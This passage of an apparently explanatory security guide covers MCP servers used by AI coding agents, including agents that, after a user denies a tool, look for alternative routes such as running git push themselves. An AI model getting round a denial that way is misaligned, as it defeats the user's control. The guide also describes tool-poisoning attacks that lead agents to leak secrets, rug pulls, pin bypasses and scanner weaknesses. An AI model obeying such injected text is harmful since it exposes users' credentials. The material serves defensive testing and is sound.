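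The Opus 4.6 results show the same effect. If each attempt on the graphical interface had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one success in 200 attempts would have been almost certain. The actual rate of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In some tests, every attempt apparently failed, but most tests had at least one success even though a single attempt usually failed.

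The average rate can also rise. An attacker who runs a remote server can reword its descriptions after each failure, and an update to the model or the host can remove a protection that used to work. The 87% is therefore an illustration of why a 1% success rate is no reason to keep a suspicious server connected, not a forecast for the developer's own agent.

### A test with dummy secrets

No published benchmark covers the developer's exact combination of model, host and settings, but she can test it herself. Shaikh and Montaruli's set-up is a good one to copy because it uses nothing worth stealing. Their test kit, mcpvenom, is open source, so she doesn't need to write any attacks.

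1. **Use a disposable virtual machine.** It should have no shared folders, no browser profile and none of her real credentials. The agent still has to reach its model provider, so she creates a separate key with a low spending limit. She blocks all other outside addresses.
2. **Plant dummy secrets.** She creates a fake access token and a fake private key, puts them where an agent would expect to find such things, and includes a different random string in each. Neither should open anything.
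3. **Run a canary server inside the machine.** It logs every request and sends nothing on. If one of her random strings appears in the log, the agent has leaked that secret.
4. **Copy her everyday settings.** The test should use the same versions of the model and host, the same approval settings, and harmless stand-ins for her usual servers. If she normally lets the agent run commands without asking, she should do so here too.
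5. **Run the tasks without the poisoned server first.** Otherwise she can't tell whether the agent resisted an attack or simply failed at the task. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't make this comparison and list that as a limitation.
6. **Connect the poisoned server and repeat the tasks.** The kit's malicious server uses stdio, so most hosts should be able to start it. She makes several different requests and runs each more than once. For each run, she notes whether the model wrote the harmful call, whether an approval prompt showed it in full, whether the canary received a request and whether a secret arrived.
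7. **Clean up.** She deletes the virtual machine and revokes the key.

A test like this is better at finding a weakness than at ruling one out. If none of 20 independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 14% by the same 95% standard. She would need about 300 attempts without a success to lower that limit to 1%. The kit's attacks also use published techniques, so a model may have seen similar ones in training and could do worse against a new one.

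A single leak is much more informative. If the fake token reaches the canary even once, she knows her current settings can expose a real one. She can then try a more resistant model or require approval for more kinds of calls, and rerun the test.

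## Judging what a security scan shows

The developer has reviewed the diagram server by hand, but she can't do that for every server. A scanner checks servers for security problems automatically. Before she relies on a result such as "high risk" or "no issues found", she needs to know what the scanner examined and how often it is wrong.

### Four ways to scan a server

The simplest scanners use pattern matching to search tool names, descriptions and schemas for suspicious wording, such as a request for secrecy, but they can't judge context. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt ran three scanners on 33 local servers. Pattern matching produced 27 alerts across 433 tools, but only six were genuine concerns. Ordinary instructions to call one tool before another triggered all eight prompt injection alerts. Another nine alerts came from a browser-control server whose tools worked as their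 author intended.

Static analysis examines source code without running it. It looks for dangerous functions, and the better tools trace whether outside input can reach them. It could find the shell command in the diagram server, but it may also flag functions that no attacker can reach.

A language model can compare a tool's code with its description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* applied this method to 19,200 tools and found a mismatch in 9.93% of them. A model asked to confirm a match could miss subtle differences, while a model asked to find a mismatch could be too quick to report one. The researchers therefore asked both questions and had the model resolve any conflict between the answers.

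A mismatch between a tool's description and its code is weak evidence of malice, because developers often change code and forget to update the description. A tool can also match its description and still be unsafe. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out that a description can say a tool copies local files without specifying which folders are allowed. Comparing description and code may also miss tool poisoning, because an instruction in the description for the model to read a key doesn't describe what the tool's own code does.

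Dynamic analysis runs the server, calls its tools and records what happens. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tried static and dynamic analysis on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Two of them had a risk score of 0 from static analysis but scored 65.3 and 60.7 in dynamic analysis. Both were written in JavaScript, so the static rules may have covered that language poorly.

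However, many servers won't run without accounts or special settings. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) could run only 35 of 100 popular repositories. A test also covers only what happens while it is running. A scan that listed the tools of MIOU's server and then immediately shut it down would probably have missed the malware download.

These methods can detect different parts of the three routes to harm:

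| Method | Code on her laptop | Text in the model's context | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching on definitions | Nothing | Known suspicious wording in definitions | Definitions that openly request secrets |
| Static analysis | Dangerous functions in the code it receives | Little, unless its rules also cover descriptions | Code that reads or sends keys |
| Comparing code with description | Behaviour that the description leaves out | False claims about a tool | Undisclosed transfers of data |
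| Running the server | What the process does during the test | Definitions and results from the test | Attempts to read dummy credentials |

None of them can show what a company does with the developer's token on its own machines.

Many products combine methods. Cisco's *MCP Scanner* lets users run pattern rules, a language model and a cloud service together or separately, so what a clean result means depends on which ones were switched on. Cisco later added a check of the code's behaviour, which needs the source. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another combination, a separate system called MCP-Guard, in which a language model helps settle the cases that pattern rules and a trained classifier leave uncertain. *MCPGuard* itself is a survey and doesn't measure any scanner's accuracy. It recommends AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that three of its authors also worked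 on.

A scanner that uses a language model is also exposed to prompt injection. Yang and colleagues, who built AI-Infra-Guard, instruct its model to treat everything it examines as data and prevent it from opening files outside the project under review. The file restriction is more dependable because it works even if the model follows a hidden instruction.

### When scanners call almost every server risky

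In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) gathered 64,611 distinct servers in a collection called MCPZoo. They used AI agents to set up and repair the servers, and got more than 37,288 running well enough for dynamic analysis. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the researchers checked by hand were correct. The scanners also gave inconsistent results, and the researchers concluded that the scanners' signals were unreliable.

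This doesn't mean that more than half of the flagged servers were safe, because a server with five alerts still has a problem if two of them are correct. But a label that applies to nearly every server is little help in choosing between them.

Other scanners produce very different results. Schipper (2026) writes in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* that his own scanner placed 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. He also cites *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), a revised version of Li and Gao's registry study. The scanner in that version found 833 vulnerable servers and 18 with suspicious descriptions among 67,057, or a little over 1%.

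When scanners disagree about a server, more than one can be right if they are looking for different things, although Schipper argues that at most one can be. A scanner that searches definitions for hidden instructions could correctly pass a server that another correctly flags for command injection. A risk rating is therefore hard to interpret unless the scanner also reports which problem it found.

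### Two scanners and 120 malicious servers

In *When MCP Servers Attack* (September 2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested whether scanners could recognise servers known to be malicious. They generated 120 servers, ten for each of 12 attack categories, and ran two open-source scanners on them. They counted a detection only if the scanner identified the attack itself and not an unrelated weakness.

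Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, now Snyk's agent-scan, caught four of the 120. All four had poisoned tool descriptions. The scanner mainly examines descriptions and the flow of information between tools, so it was unlikely to find attacks elsewhere.

AI-Infra-Guard, using GPT-4o, did much better. The table shows its detections out of ten for tools, for resources (data a server offers the host) and for prompts (templates the user can select).

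| Part of the server | Attack in the description | Attack in the code | Attack in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Resources | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Prompts | 5 | 10 | Among its weaker results |

In the remaining three categories, it caught all ten attacks in startup code, eight in launch or connection settings, and none in the server's name and other general information. Overall, it found 37 of the 40 attacks in code but only nine of the 40 in names and descriptions, so a developer who used it would still have had good reason to read the definitions herself.

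Zhao and colleagues built the servers from a small pool of parts, so ten servers in a category weren't ten independent tests. They also included no harmless servers, so the test couldn't measure false alarms, and a scanner that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. The scanners and their models have probably improved since 2025.

The two scanners also had practical drawbacks. AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50 per scan, and its results varied. The other scanner, mcp-scan, had to launch a server to read its definitions, so a developer should run such a scanner only inside a disposable virtual machine.

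### SCAN-MCP and its four competitors

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) introduced SCAN-MCP, a scanner that also looks for flaws in how a server's tools work together. In one example, a server had a tool that ran commands but refused dangerous ones, and another that wrote files. Each seemed reasonably safe alone, but an attacker could use the file-writing tool to put a forbidden command in a script, then run the script with the command tool.

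SCAN-MCP works in three stages:

1. It finds the function behind each tool and collects the local code that the function uses.
2. A language model proposes paths by which outside input could reach a dangerous operation, within one tool or through several. Fixed rules remove implausible paths.
3. The model drafts a test for each remaining path and predicts a visible effect, such as a changed file.

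SCAN-MCP scanned 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports, 31% of which involved more than one tool. The reports are unconfirmed, and several may describe the same defect. The researchers checked by hand only the reports from a sample of 100 servers, on which they also ran four other detectors. They confirmed a report if they could reproduce the predicted effect on an isolated machine.

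| Detector | Method | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | Static analysis and a language model | 150 | 124 | 82.67% |
| Language model alone | Reads the whole repository | 126 | 64 | 50.79% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model with tools for reading code | 191 | 70 | 36.65% |
| Semgrep | Static analysis rules | 141 | 27 | 19.15% |
| Cisco's scanner | Compares code with description | 2 | 0 | 0% |

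A SCAN-MCP alert was therefore more than twice as likely to be right as one from AI-Infra-Guard. Zha and colleagues counted a report as unconfirmed if they lacked an account or service needed to test it, so some of the other 26 may be real. There is less evidence about reports on large servers, because servers with at least 50 tools accounted for 30.9% of the multi-tool reports in the full collection but none in the sample.

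The last column doesn't show how many flaws each detector missed. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed flaws in single tools that SCAN-MCP had missed. When the researchers removed SCAN-MCP's filters, it found 44 more real flaws, but the share of its reports that were confirmed fell to 32.37%. A developer with time to check alerts might prefer the version without filters.

Cisco's result of zero may also be a poor measure of its scanner's value. The researchers tested a mode that checks whether code matches its description, and a tool can match its description and still have a serious flaw.

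SCAN-MCP also assumes that the server isn't malicious. It looks for mistakes that an outsider could exploit, so its 82.67% figure doesn't show how well it would recognise malware like MIOU's.

### Ten malicious servers in a thousand

If malicious servers are rare, even a fairly good scanner can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of 1,000 servers are malicious, and that a scanner flags 80% of those and 30% of the rest. It would flag 8 malicious servers and 297 harmless ones.

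| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not malicious | 297 | 693 | 990 |
| Total | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

The scanner raises 305 alarms, of which 8 are right:

8 ÷ 305 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%

An alarm therefore raises the chance that a server is malicious from 1% to only 2.6%. A clean result lowers it to 2 in 695, or about 0.3%.

Catching all ten malicious servers would hardly help, since only 10 of 307 alarms, or 3.3%, would then be right. Flagging fewer harmless servers would help far more. If the scanner still caught eight malicious servers but flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, about 45% of its alarms would be right. A scanner that flagged 96.89% of these servers as risky would give the developer almost no information, because even if it caught all ten malicious ones, only about 1% of its alarms would be right.

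What a scan result shows also depends on where the server came from. Suppose 200 in 1,000 servers from unknown accounts are malicious. With the original scanner, 40% of the flagged servers would be malicious, but so would 6.7% of the servers with a clean result. That is a higher share than among the flagged servers in the first example, so a clean scan can't make up for a failed provenance check.

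Alarms about ordinary flaws are more often right than alarms about malice because ordinary flaws are much more common. This is one reason SCAN-MCP's 82.67% and the 2.6% in this example can both be realistic.

### After a flag

The developer already knows of one real flaw in the diagram server, so she can use the version she reviewed to test a scanner. Suppose she runs one in a disposable virtual machine and gets three alerts:

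- "Prompt injection" refers to the sentence that tells the model to use the diagram tool first. She has already judged this to be advertising.
- "Database access" refers to the code that reads the database schema. A diagram tool needs to do this, so she only checks that it reads the schema and not the customer records.
- "Command injection" refers to the filename in the shell command. This is the flaw she found herself.

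She could sort these alerts quickly because each one pointed to a particular sentence or line of code. If a scanner gives only a score, she should look for a detailed report or use another scanner.

If an alert suggests malice, such as startup code that downloads and runs a program, a developer shouldn't start the server again to see what happens. She should reject it unless she can quickly find an innocent explanation in the code. If the server only draws diagrams, for example, she loses little by rejecting it, even if its author meant no harm.

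For a server that would be hard to replace, a second scanner can help if it uses a different method. Two scanners that search for the same phrases are likely to raise the same false alarm.

### After a clean result

When the author publishes the corrected version, the developer scans it again. Suppose she gets no alerts. Before she gives that result any weight, she checks what the scanner actually examined:

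1. **The version.** The scan should cover the exact package she plans to run. Schipper classed 20,417 of the grades in his own index as stale in September 2026.
2. **The material.** The scanner may have read the package, the repository or only the tool definitions. If it ran the server, the report should show which tools it called and whether those calls worked.
3. **The exclusions.** Yang and colleagues instruct AI-Infra-Guard's model to report only flaws that an attacker can trigger remotely, and to discard or downgrade the rest. The model might therefore dismiss a flaw in a local server, even though a stranger could reach it through a crash report and the developer's agent.

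Because the scanner found the shell command in the old version, its clean result on the new one is some evidence that the correction worked. If it had missed the command, the clean result would mean very little. She can confirm the correction by reading the few lines that changed. The scan is much weaker evidence that the server has no other flaws, so she still limits what the server can reach.

### When there is no source to scan

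A scanner can check the error-tracking server's tool definitions and the results of ordinary calls, even though the developer can't scan the server's code. Yang and colleagues note that this is enough to look for tool poisoning. But it can't show how the company stores her data or who can use her token.

Some scanners also send hostile test inputs to a live server. Anyone running one against a company's service should get permission first. Yang and colleagues advise judging the server by its response. If a tool merely repeats the test input, that isn't evidence of a flaw.

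Dashboards can make a server look safe when its source was never analysed. Schipper warns that they often show "we found nothing" and "we never looked" in the same green. His own site replaces a good grade with "insufficient evidence" if the scanner never analysed the source, which applied to 1,944 servers in September 2026.

For the error-tracking server, she therefore relies mainly on the company's identity and record, and on any independent audit it will share. She mainly has to decide how much access to give the agent's token. If the diagram server's author had published only compiled code, she would have had less reason to accept the gap. She could have run the program in a virtual machine with dummy secrets and watched what it did, but for such a simple tool it would be easier to choose one whose code she can read.

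## Keeping a server as it was when approved

The author has corrected the diagram server, and the developer has reviewed, scanned and approved the new version. Her findings apply only to that version. A rug pull is a change that makes a server or its tool definitions harmful after the user has approved them. The change may come from the server's author, someone who has stolen the author's password, or the maintainer of a library that the developer has never heard of.

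### Four things that can change

| What can change | Who can change it | What the host notices |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions of a remote server | The operator, or whoever takes over its machines or domain | It receives the new text but needn't ask the user again |
| The server's package | The publisher, or someone with the publisher's account | Usually nothing, if the launch command names no version |
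| The package's dependencies | The publisher of any of them, or a thief | Usually nothing, and the server's version number stays the same |
| The local configuration | The developer, colleagues who share the project, and any program or agent that can write the file | Depends on the host |

Hosts are in the best position to catch changes to tool definitions, because a host receives the full definitions each time it fetches the tool list and could compare them with the approved ones. MCP doesn't require this comparison. A developer can check whether her host makes it by approving a harmless test server, changing one word in a tool description and reconnecting.

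### The email tool that turned

The best-known rug pull, in September 2025, involved `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address he apparently controlled. The emails still reached their recipients, and the agent received a success message.

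Comparing tool definitions would not have exposed the change. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* identifies that line as the only notable code difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. The line is in the code that assembles the email, so the tool's name and parameters stayed the same.

The package had hardly any history, although Koi presents the case as a warning about tools that work properly for months before becoming malicious. By Snyk's timeline, the first version appeared on 15 September and version 1.0.18 two days later. The package was gone from npm by 25 September. A developer who never installed a release less than two weeks old would have avoided it.

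Its reach is also uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth were in active use. From this it estimated that the package was stealing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. The Hacker News (2025) put total downloads at 1,643. The two download figures could both be right, since the package was available for only about ten days, but neither measures how many people sent email through it.

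Pinning a server means fixing its exact version or content, and ideally that of all its dependencies, so that it can't change unnoticed. Bishop Fox's *Otto-Support* points out that users who had pinned an earlier version were unaffected. Pinning would not have helped someone who first installed version 1.0.16 and pinned that. Installed copies kept running after the developer deleted the package from npm. Anyone who pins a server therefore needs to check the pinned version against malware records such as OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which appeared on 26 September.

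### An approval that outlived the command

The local configuration can change without any update to the server. In August 2025, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, described how Cursor let this happen. Cursor tied a user's approval to the name of a server's entry and not to the command in it, so an attack could go as follows:

1. Someone with write access to a shared repository adds an MCP entry with a harmless command.
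2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor and approves the entry.
3. The attacker keeps the entry's name but replaces the command.
4. Cursor runs the new command on the colleague's machine without a warning or another approval prompt.

According to Check Point's *CVE-2025-54136*, the command would then run every time the colleague opened the project. The flaw affected Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier, and version 1.3 fixed it, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136*.

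Check Point calls the flaw critical, while The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives it a score of 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high. The lower rating seems right because the attacker needed write access to a branch the victim used, or the ability to write files on the victim's machine. Anyone with that access could probably do damage in other ways, such as through a build script. But somebody has to run a build script before it can do harm, and this attack only required the victim to open the project.

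A host can avoid this flaw by tying approval to the whole entry, including the command, its arguments and its environment variables. But an entry such as `npx -y postmark-mcp` stays the same when the package becomes harmful, so the approval still applies.

### One pinned release, 15 sets of dependencies

The usual remedy is to put a version number in the command. Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* recommends this and says that "a pinned version cannot be silently swapped underneath." That may be true of the server's own package, but measurements by the network security company Corelight show that it isn't true of all the package's dependencies.

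*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports what James Lagermann of Corelight found on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. AI assistants there started their MCP servers with uvx, a package runner for Python, and each entry in the configuration named an exact release or commit. Over five weeks, one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although its configuration and version number never changed. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, a library for login tokens and the MCP software development kit.

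The cause was how the launcher installed one community server. The project had a lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency and a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the package's contents. The launcher did not use that file. It read the looser list of requirements in the package itself and chose versions again from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

npm packages can be just as loose. All five dependencies of `postmark-mcp` were declared as ranges, so even the harmless version 1.0.15 would have accepted newer releases of each.

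Most launches on the Corelight workstation reused a stored environment. An assistant started one server 162 times in a week, but the cache held only 19 builds of it, about one every two days. This matters because a hijacked release may be live for only minutes or hours. Suppose that a malicious version of one dependency is available for three hours, and that the launcher rebuilds the server at a random moment in each 48-hour period. The chance that a rebuild falls within those three hours is:

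3 ÷ 48 ≈ 0.06, or 6%

That is a modest risk for one developer in one incident, but 6% of machines is a good result for an attacker whose target is a library installed on thousands.

Such attacks reach MCP servers. Shai-Hulud is a worm, malware that spreads itself by publishing infected versions of packages through the accounts of developers it has compromised. In June 2026, a variant on PyPI hit MCP-themed packages and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* warns that attackers on npm published their malicious versions as patch releases, the smallest kind of update. A version requirement that accepts only patches, such as `~1.2.3`, would still have allowed those versions.

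Corelight measured changes rather than attacks, and Zorz doesn't describe any of the new versions as malicious. But the servers on that workstation had considerable access. In one week, they made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the company lab's firewall.

Lagermann also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and the lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation fetched dependencies afresh from a public registry. Some of these servers do so at every launch. Others do so only when someone installs them or builds a container image, which makes them much less exposed. The sample wasn't random. Lagermann says every administrator he has spoken to was using at least one such server, but he doesn't say how many administrators he has spoken to.

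Corelight then froze five servers. It pinned each to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched the installed copy directly and switched off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started a total of 457 times, and their installed packages always matched the lists from installation day. Two weeks is a short trial, but a frozen server should not need to fetch anything at launch, so a longer trial would probably give the same result.

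### When the agent didn't check the pin

A pin also fails if the software that installs the server doesn't enforce it. On 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed such a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed plugins. A plugin is a package of agent extensions and can include MCP servers.

Plugin marketplaces often pin a plugin to a commit, an exact snapshot of the code in its Git repository, identified by a 40-character hash. The four agents requested that commit from Git but never checked what they received. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could name a branch so that Git returned the branch's code instead of the pinned commit. The agent then installed the attacker's code and reported that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI used a different sequence of Git commands, but a misleading branch name could defeat it too.

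The repair is small. As Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains, the agent only has to look up which commit it has actually checked out and stop if that isn't the pinned one. The vendors responded very differently:

| Vendor | Product | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| OpenAI | Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR Security verified the fix on 12 August |
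| Microsoft | GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September |
| Google | Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

AIR Security had told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found that the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't mention the fix, so users who read them would have seen no reason to update quickly. OpenAI's changelog does mention the new check. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number, and none of the vendors had published an advisory. GitHub's documentation still said that changes to a repository's branches couldn't affect a pinned installation.

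AIR Security's headline claim of "zero-click" code execution affecting millions of agents needs some qualification. Sakis (2026) notes in *Plugin4Shell* that the attack works without a click only if automatic updates are on. The attacker must also control the repository of a plugin that the victim uses. AIR Security says that GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so plugins hosted there were safe from the main version of the attack, though not from the version that worked on Gemini CLI. The company sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected.

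However, an attacker could realistically gain control of a repository. In earlier research, AIR Security reported that 925 skills already in use could have been hijacked through their repositories. A developer who uses Copilot can turn off automatic plugin updates and install only plugins hosted on GitHub. With any agent, she can use Git to find the current commit in the plugin's folder and compare it with the pinned commit.

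### Freezing the diagram server

Corelight's method works for the developer's diagram server too. An npm package normally arrives without its author's lock file, so she makes her own.

1. **Write a lock file.** In an empty folder, she runs `npm install --package-lock-only` with the package name and the exact version she reviewed. npm chooses a version of every dependency and records each with its hash, but installs nothing. If she adds `--before` and a date, npm ignores anything published later. A date one or two weeks back would exclude a release that somebody hijacked this morning, as long as the version she reviewed is older than that.
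2. **Install once.** She runs `npm ci --ignore-scripts`, which installs exactly what the lock file lists and stops if a download doesn't match its hash. The second part keeps installation scripts from running. A few packages need theirs, and she reads those before she allows them. For a Python server, pip has a similar check, `--require-hashes`.
3. **Launch the installed copy.** In her host's settings, she replaces `npx` with `node` and the full path to the server's program. From then on, starting the server involves no registry. She also turns off any update check in the server itself.
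4. **Store a hash of the definitions.** She sends `tools/list` to the installed server, sorts the tools by name so that a different order doesn't cause a false alarm, and calculates a hash of the result. She keeps the text as well, because a hash can reveal that something changed but not what.
5. **Record the configuration.** She puts the server's entry in her personal settings, where colleagues can't edit it through a shared repository, and saves a copy.
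6. **Treat any difference as a new server.** If the definitions, the lock file or the entry no longer match, she disconnects the server, compares the old and new text and approves it again only after a review.

The hashes in a lock file guarantee only that a developer keeps getting the same packages. If one of them was already malicious when she made the file, she will keep installing the malicious version. A server that runs under her account could also rewrite both its own files and the stored hashes, so the reference copies belong somewhere the server can't write to.

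Some authors offer their server as a container image, which Stacklok recommends. An image already contains the dependencies, and a developer can pin it by its digest, a hash of the whole image. If she builds the image herself from the author's instructions, the build may fetch new dependencies each time, so the server may no longer match the one she approved.

Only the fourth and sixth steps protect her from changes the company makes to the error-tracking server, because the code stays on the company's machines. Ideally, the comparison should run every time the host fetches the definitions. If her host can't do that, a gateway between the host and the server could. A script that she runs each morning would help, but it would miss harmful text that the operator served for an hour in the afternoon. She should run the script with her usual account, because the list of tools may depend on the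 caller's permissions.

Large services often improve their tool descriptions, so most alarms will come from harmless changes. The comparison should show her only the changed lines so that she doesn't have to reread all sixty definitions. She can approve a spelling correction in a few seconds, but a new parameter or a sentence about another server's tools deserves the full review.

### The cost of standing still

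A frozen server doesn't receive security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, including some important for security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists both rug pulls and outdated versions among the risks of MCP. A developer who reduces one of these risks by changing her update habits tends to increase the other.

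An operator who had pinned Langflow 1.12.8 and forgotten about it, for example, would have stayed exposed to its two critical flaws.

How quickly to update depends on who can reach the flaw. Langflow accepts requests over a network, while the diagram server receives them only from the developer's host, so an attacker has to go through her agent. Many flaws in the diagram server's dependencies will also be in code that it never uses. She can therefore wait a few days before installing most fixes, though she would have less time if the server read files from strangers.

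A developer who freezes a server at its approved version can still learn about flaws in it without installing anything. `npm audit` compares her lock file with a database of known vulnerabilities. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked every night and updates any affected server the next morning. For one developer with a diagram tool, a weekly automatic check and a routine update every month or two are probably enough.

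An urgent fix is hard to judge because it can look like a hijacked release, which is also a small new version that nobody has had time to examine. An advisory helps to tell them apart, especially if it names the fixed version and comes from somewhere other than the package's own page. If the developer finds one, she updates that one dependency, leaves the others alone and makes a new lock file. If she can't, she can disconnect the server for a week and draw her diagrams another way.

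When she does update, she can read what changed in the server itself, which may be a few dozen lines. She can't do the same for 40 dependencies, so she has to rely on the age of each release and the absence of reports against it, which is weaker protection than her review of the original server. Still, she decides when to update and has one date to look back to if something goes wrong. On Corelight's workstation, the dependencies changed about every two or three days without anyone deciding to update them.

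### What a signature would add

Several proposals would have publishers sign their servers or tool definitions. Anyone with the publisher's public key can then check that the holder of the matching private key signed that exact text. Bishop Fox recommends that organisations keep internal registries of signed plugins. Hou and colleagues propose SMCP, an extension of the protocol that would admit only servers and agents with a verified identity in a trusted registry, require both sides of each connection to prove who they are, and log important actions.

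The developer's stored hash and a publisher's signature answer different questions. A hash tells her whether something differs from what she approved, and a signature tells her who produced it. They would have these results against the kinds of change described so far:

| Change | Signature check | Comparison with stored hashes |
|---|---|---|
| The author adds a harmful line, as in `postmark-mcp` | Passes, because he signs the new version himself | The package differs; the definitions don't |
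| A thief publishes a version through a stolen npm account | Fails, if the author kept his key elsewhere | The package differs |
| A new owner of an expired domain serves altered definitions | Fails | The definitions differ |
| A remote operator changes the code and keeps the definitions | Passes | No difference |
| Someone edits the launch command in her settings | Doesn't apply | The settings entry differs |

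The first row gives the most serious objection to relying on signatures. Bishop Fox notes that the attacker in the Postmark case was the package's developer. A signature would therefore have been genuine, and a user who took it as a sign of safety would have been worse off than a user who had no signature to go on. Verifying identity might deter some developers, since they would be easier to find afterwards, but Koi describes the Postmark developer as an engineer who used his real name, which apparently didn't deter him.

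A signature also can't show that a definition is true. A publisher can sign a definition that describes a tool as reading only the database schema when its code also copies customer records. Signed definitions can even help an impostor who takes over an expired domain. The impostor could copy the old definitions with their signatures, which would pass both checks, and collect whatever the agent sends. Hou and colleagues propose proof of identity at each connection, which would catch this unless the impostor also had the old owner's key.

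Signatures would be most useful for a server that changes often and legitimately. If the error-tracking company revised its descriptions every week, signed definitions would let the user's host show her the company's changes as a short list of differences, and disconnect at once if a change arrived without the company's signature. But publishers would have to sign their definitions, and hosts would have to check the signatures. Her diagram server is an installed copy that nobody can update from outside, so a signature would matter only when she chooses to replace it.

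## Setting approvals, permissions and credentials

The diagram server is now pinned to a version the developer has read, and companies she trusts publish the other two. She still has to decide which servers her host may start, which of their tools the agent can use, which calls need her approval, and which credentials each server holds. Deciding in that order saves work because she doesn't have to write approval rules for tools she has switched off.

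### Which servers may run

An allowlist names the servers that a host may load and blocks all others. By default, anyone running Claude Code can connect any server, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*. Administrators can disable MCP, deploy a fixed set of servers, publish a list for users to choose from, or block only known bad servers. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) and OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describe similar controls.

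| Host | What an entry can match | A gap to know about |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Web address, exact command with arguments, or name | Users can broaden the list unless administrators also set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` |
| GitHub Copilot | Web address, exact command with arguments, or name | As of August 2026, only the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code enforced the list |
| Codex | Name together with a command or web address | Rules delivered from the cloud can lapse |

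Anthropic and GitHub warn that a server's name alone is not a security control, because users choose the names and can call any server `github`. An entry that specifies the server's command or address is much harder to get around. OpenAI's example for a local server lists only a command. If the approved command is `npx`, administrators should test whether Codex also compares the arguments, because otherwise the entry could admit any package on npm. Claude Code compares the arguments, but Anthropic notes that it ignores environment variables, some of which change what Node.js loads at startup.

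The hosts also handle failures differently. Copilot blocks a server if it can't verify the configuration. According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, Codex starts without the cloud rules if it has no valid stored copy and can't fetch a new one. A local rules file avoids this dependence on the network.

A developer who administers her own laptop can use these controls too. If she puts a `managed-mcp.json` file in Claude Code's system folder, Claude Code ignores server entries from repositories and from her personal settings. Changing the file takes administrator rights, so an agent that runs under her ordinary account can't add a server, even if instructions on a web page lead it to try. Any user of the machine can read the file, so she keeps credentials out of it. An allowlist can't detect changes to the server behind an approved address or command, so she still needs the frozen copy and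 the comparison of definitions.

### Which tools the agent gets

A code-hosting server may offer dozens of tools, and this developer's agent needs only a few to read issues and open pull requests. If she switches off the tools that merge code, delete branches or change repository settings, a hostile instruction can't make the agent use them through that server.

Codex has separate lists of enabled and disabled tools for each server, according to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*. The enabled list is safer because any tool the server adds later stays off until the developer lists it. Claude Code has deny, ask and allow rules for tools. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that a deny rule always overrides the others, so she can't deny a whole server and then allow one of its tools. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode works more like an enabled list, since it refuses any tool she hasn't approved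 in advance.

Claude Code enforces permission rules itself instead of relying on the model to follow them. A line in an instruction file telling the agent never to merge code is weaker, because an attacker's text can lead the model to ignore it.

Some servers have their own access settings. GitHub's server, for example, has a read-only mode, which about 17% of its users enable, according to Model Context Protocol. Many of the others probably leave it off because they want their agent to open pull requests, but someone who only wants summaries of issues loses nothing by enabling it.

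An agent may reach the same goal another way after a tool is switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents look for alternative paths after a user denies a request. An agent without a merge tool might run `git push` in the terminal with the developer's login. The developer therefore needs to put the same restrictions on terminal commands, and to use a credential without permission for the actions she wants to prevent.

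### Four hints about what a tool does

The annotations in a tool definition can include four hints about the tool's behaviour.

| Hint | What it indicates | Default | What a host might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False | Skip the approval prompt if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | True | Show a warning |
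| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
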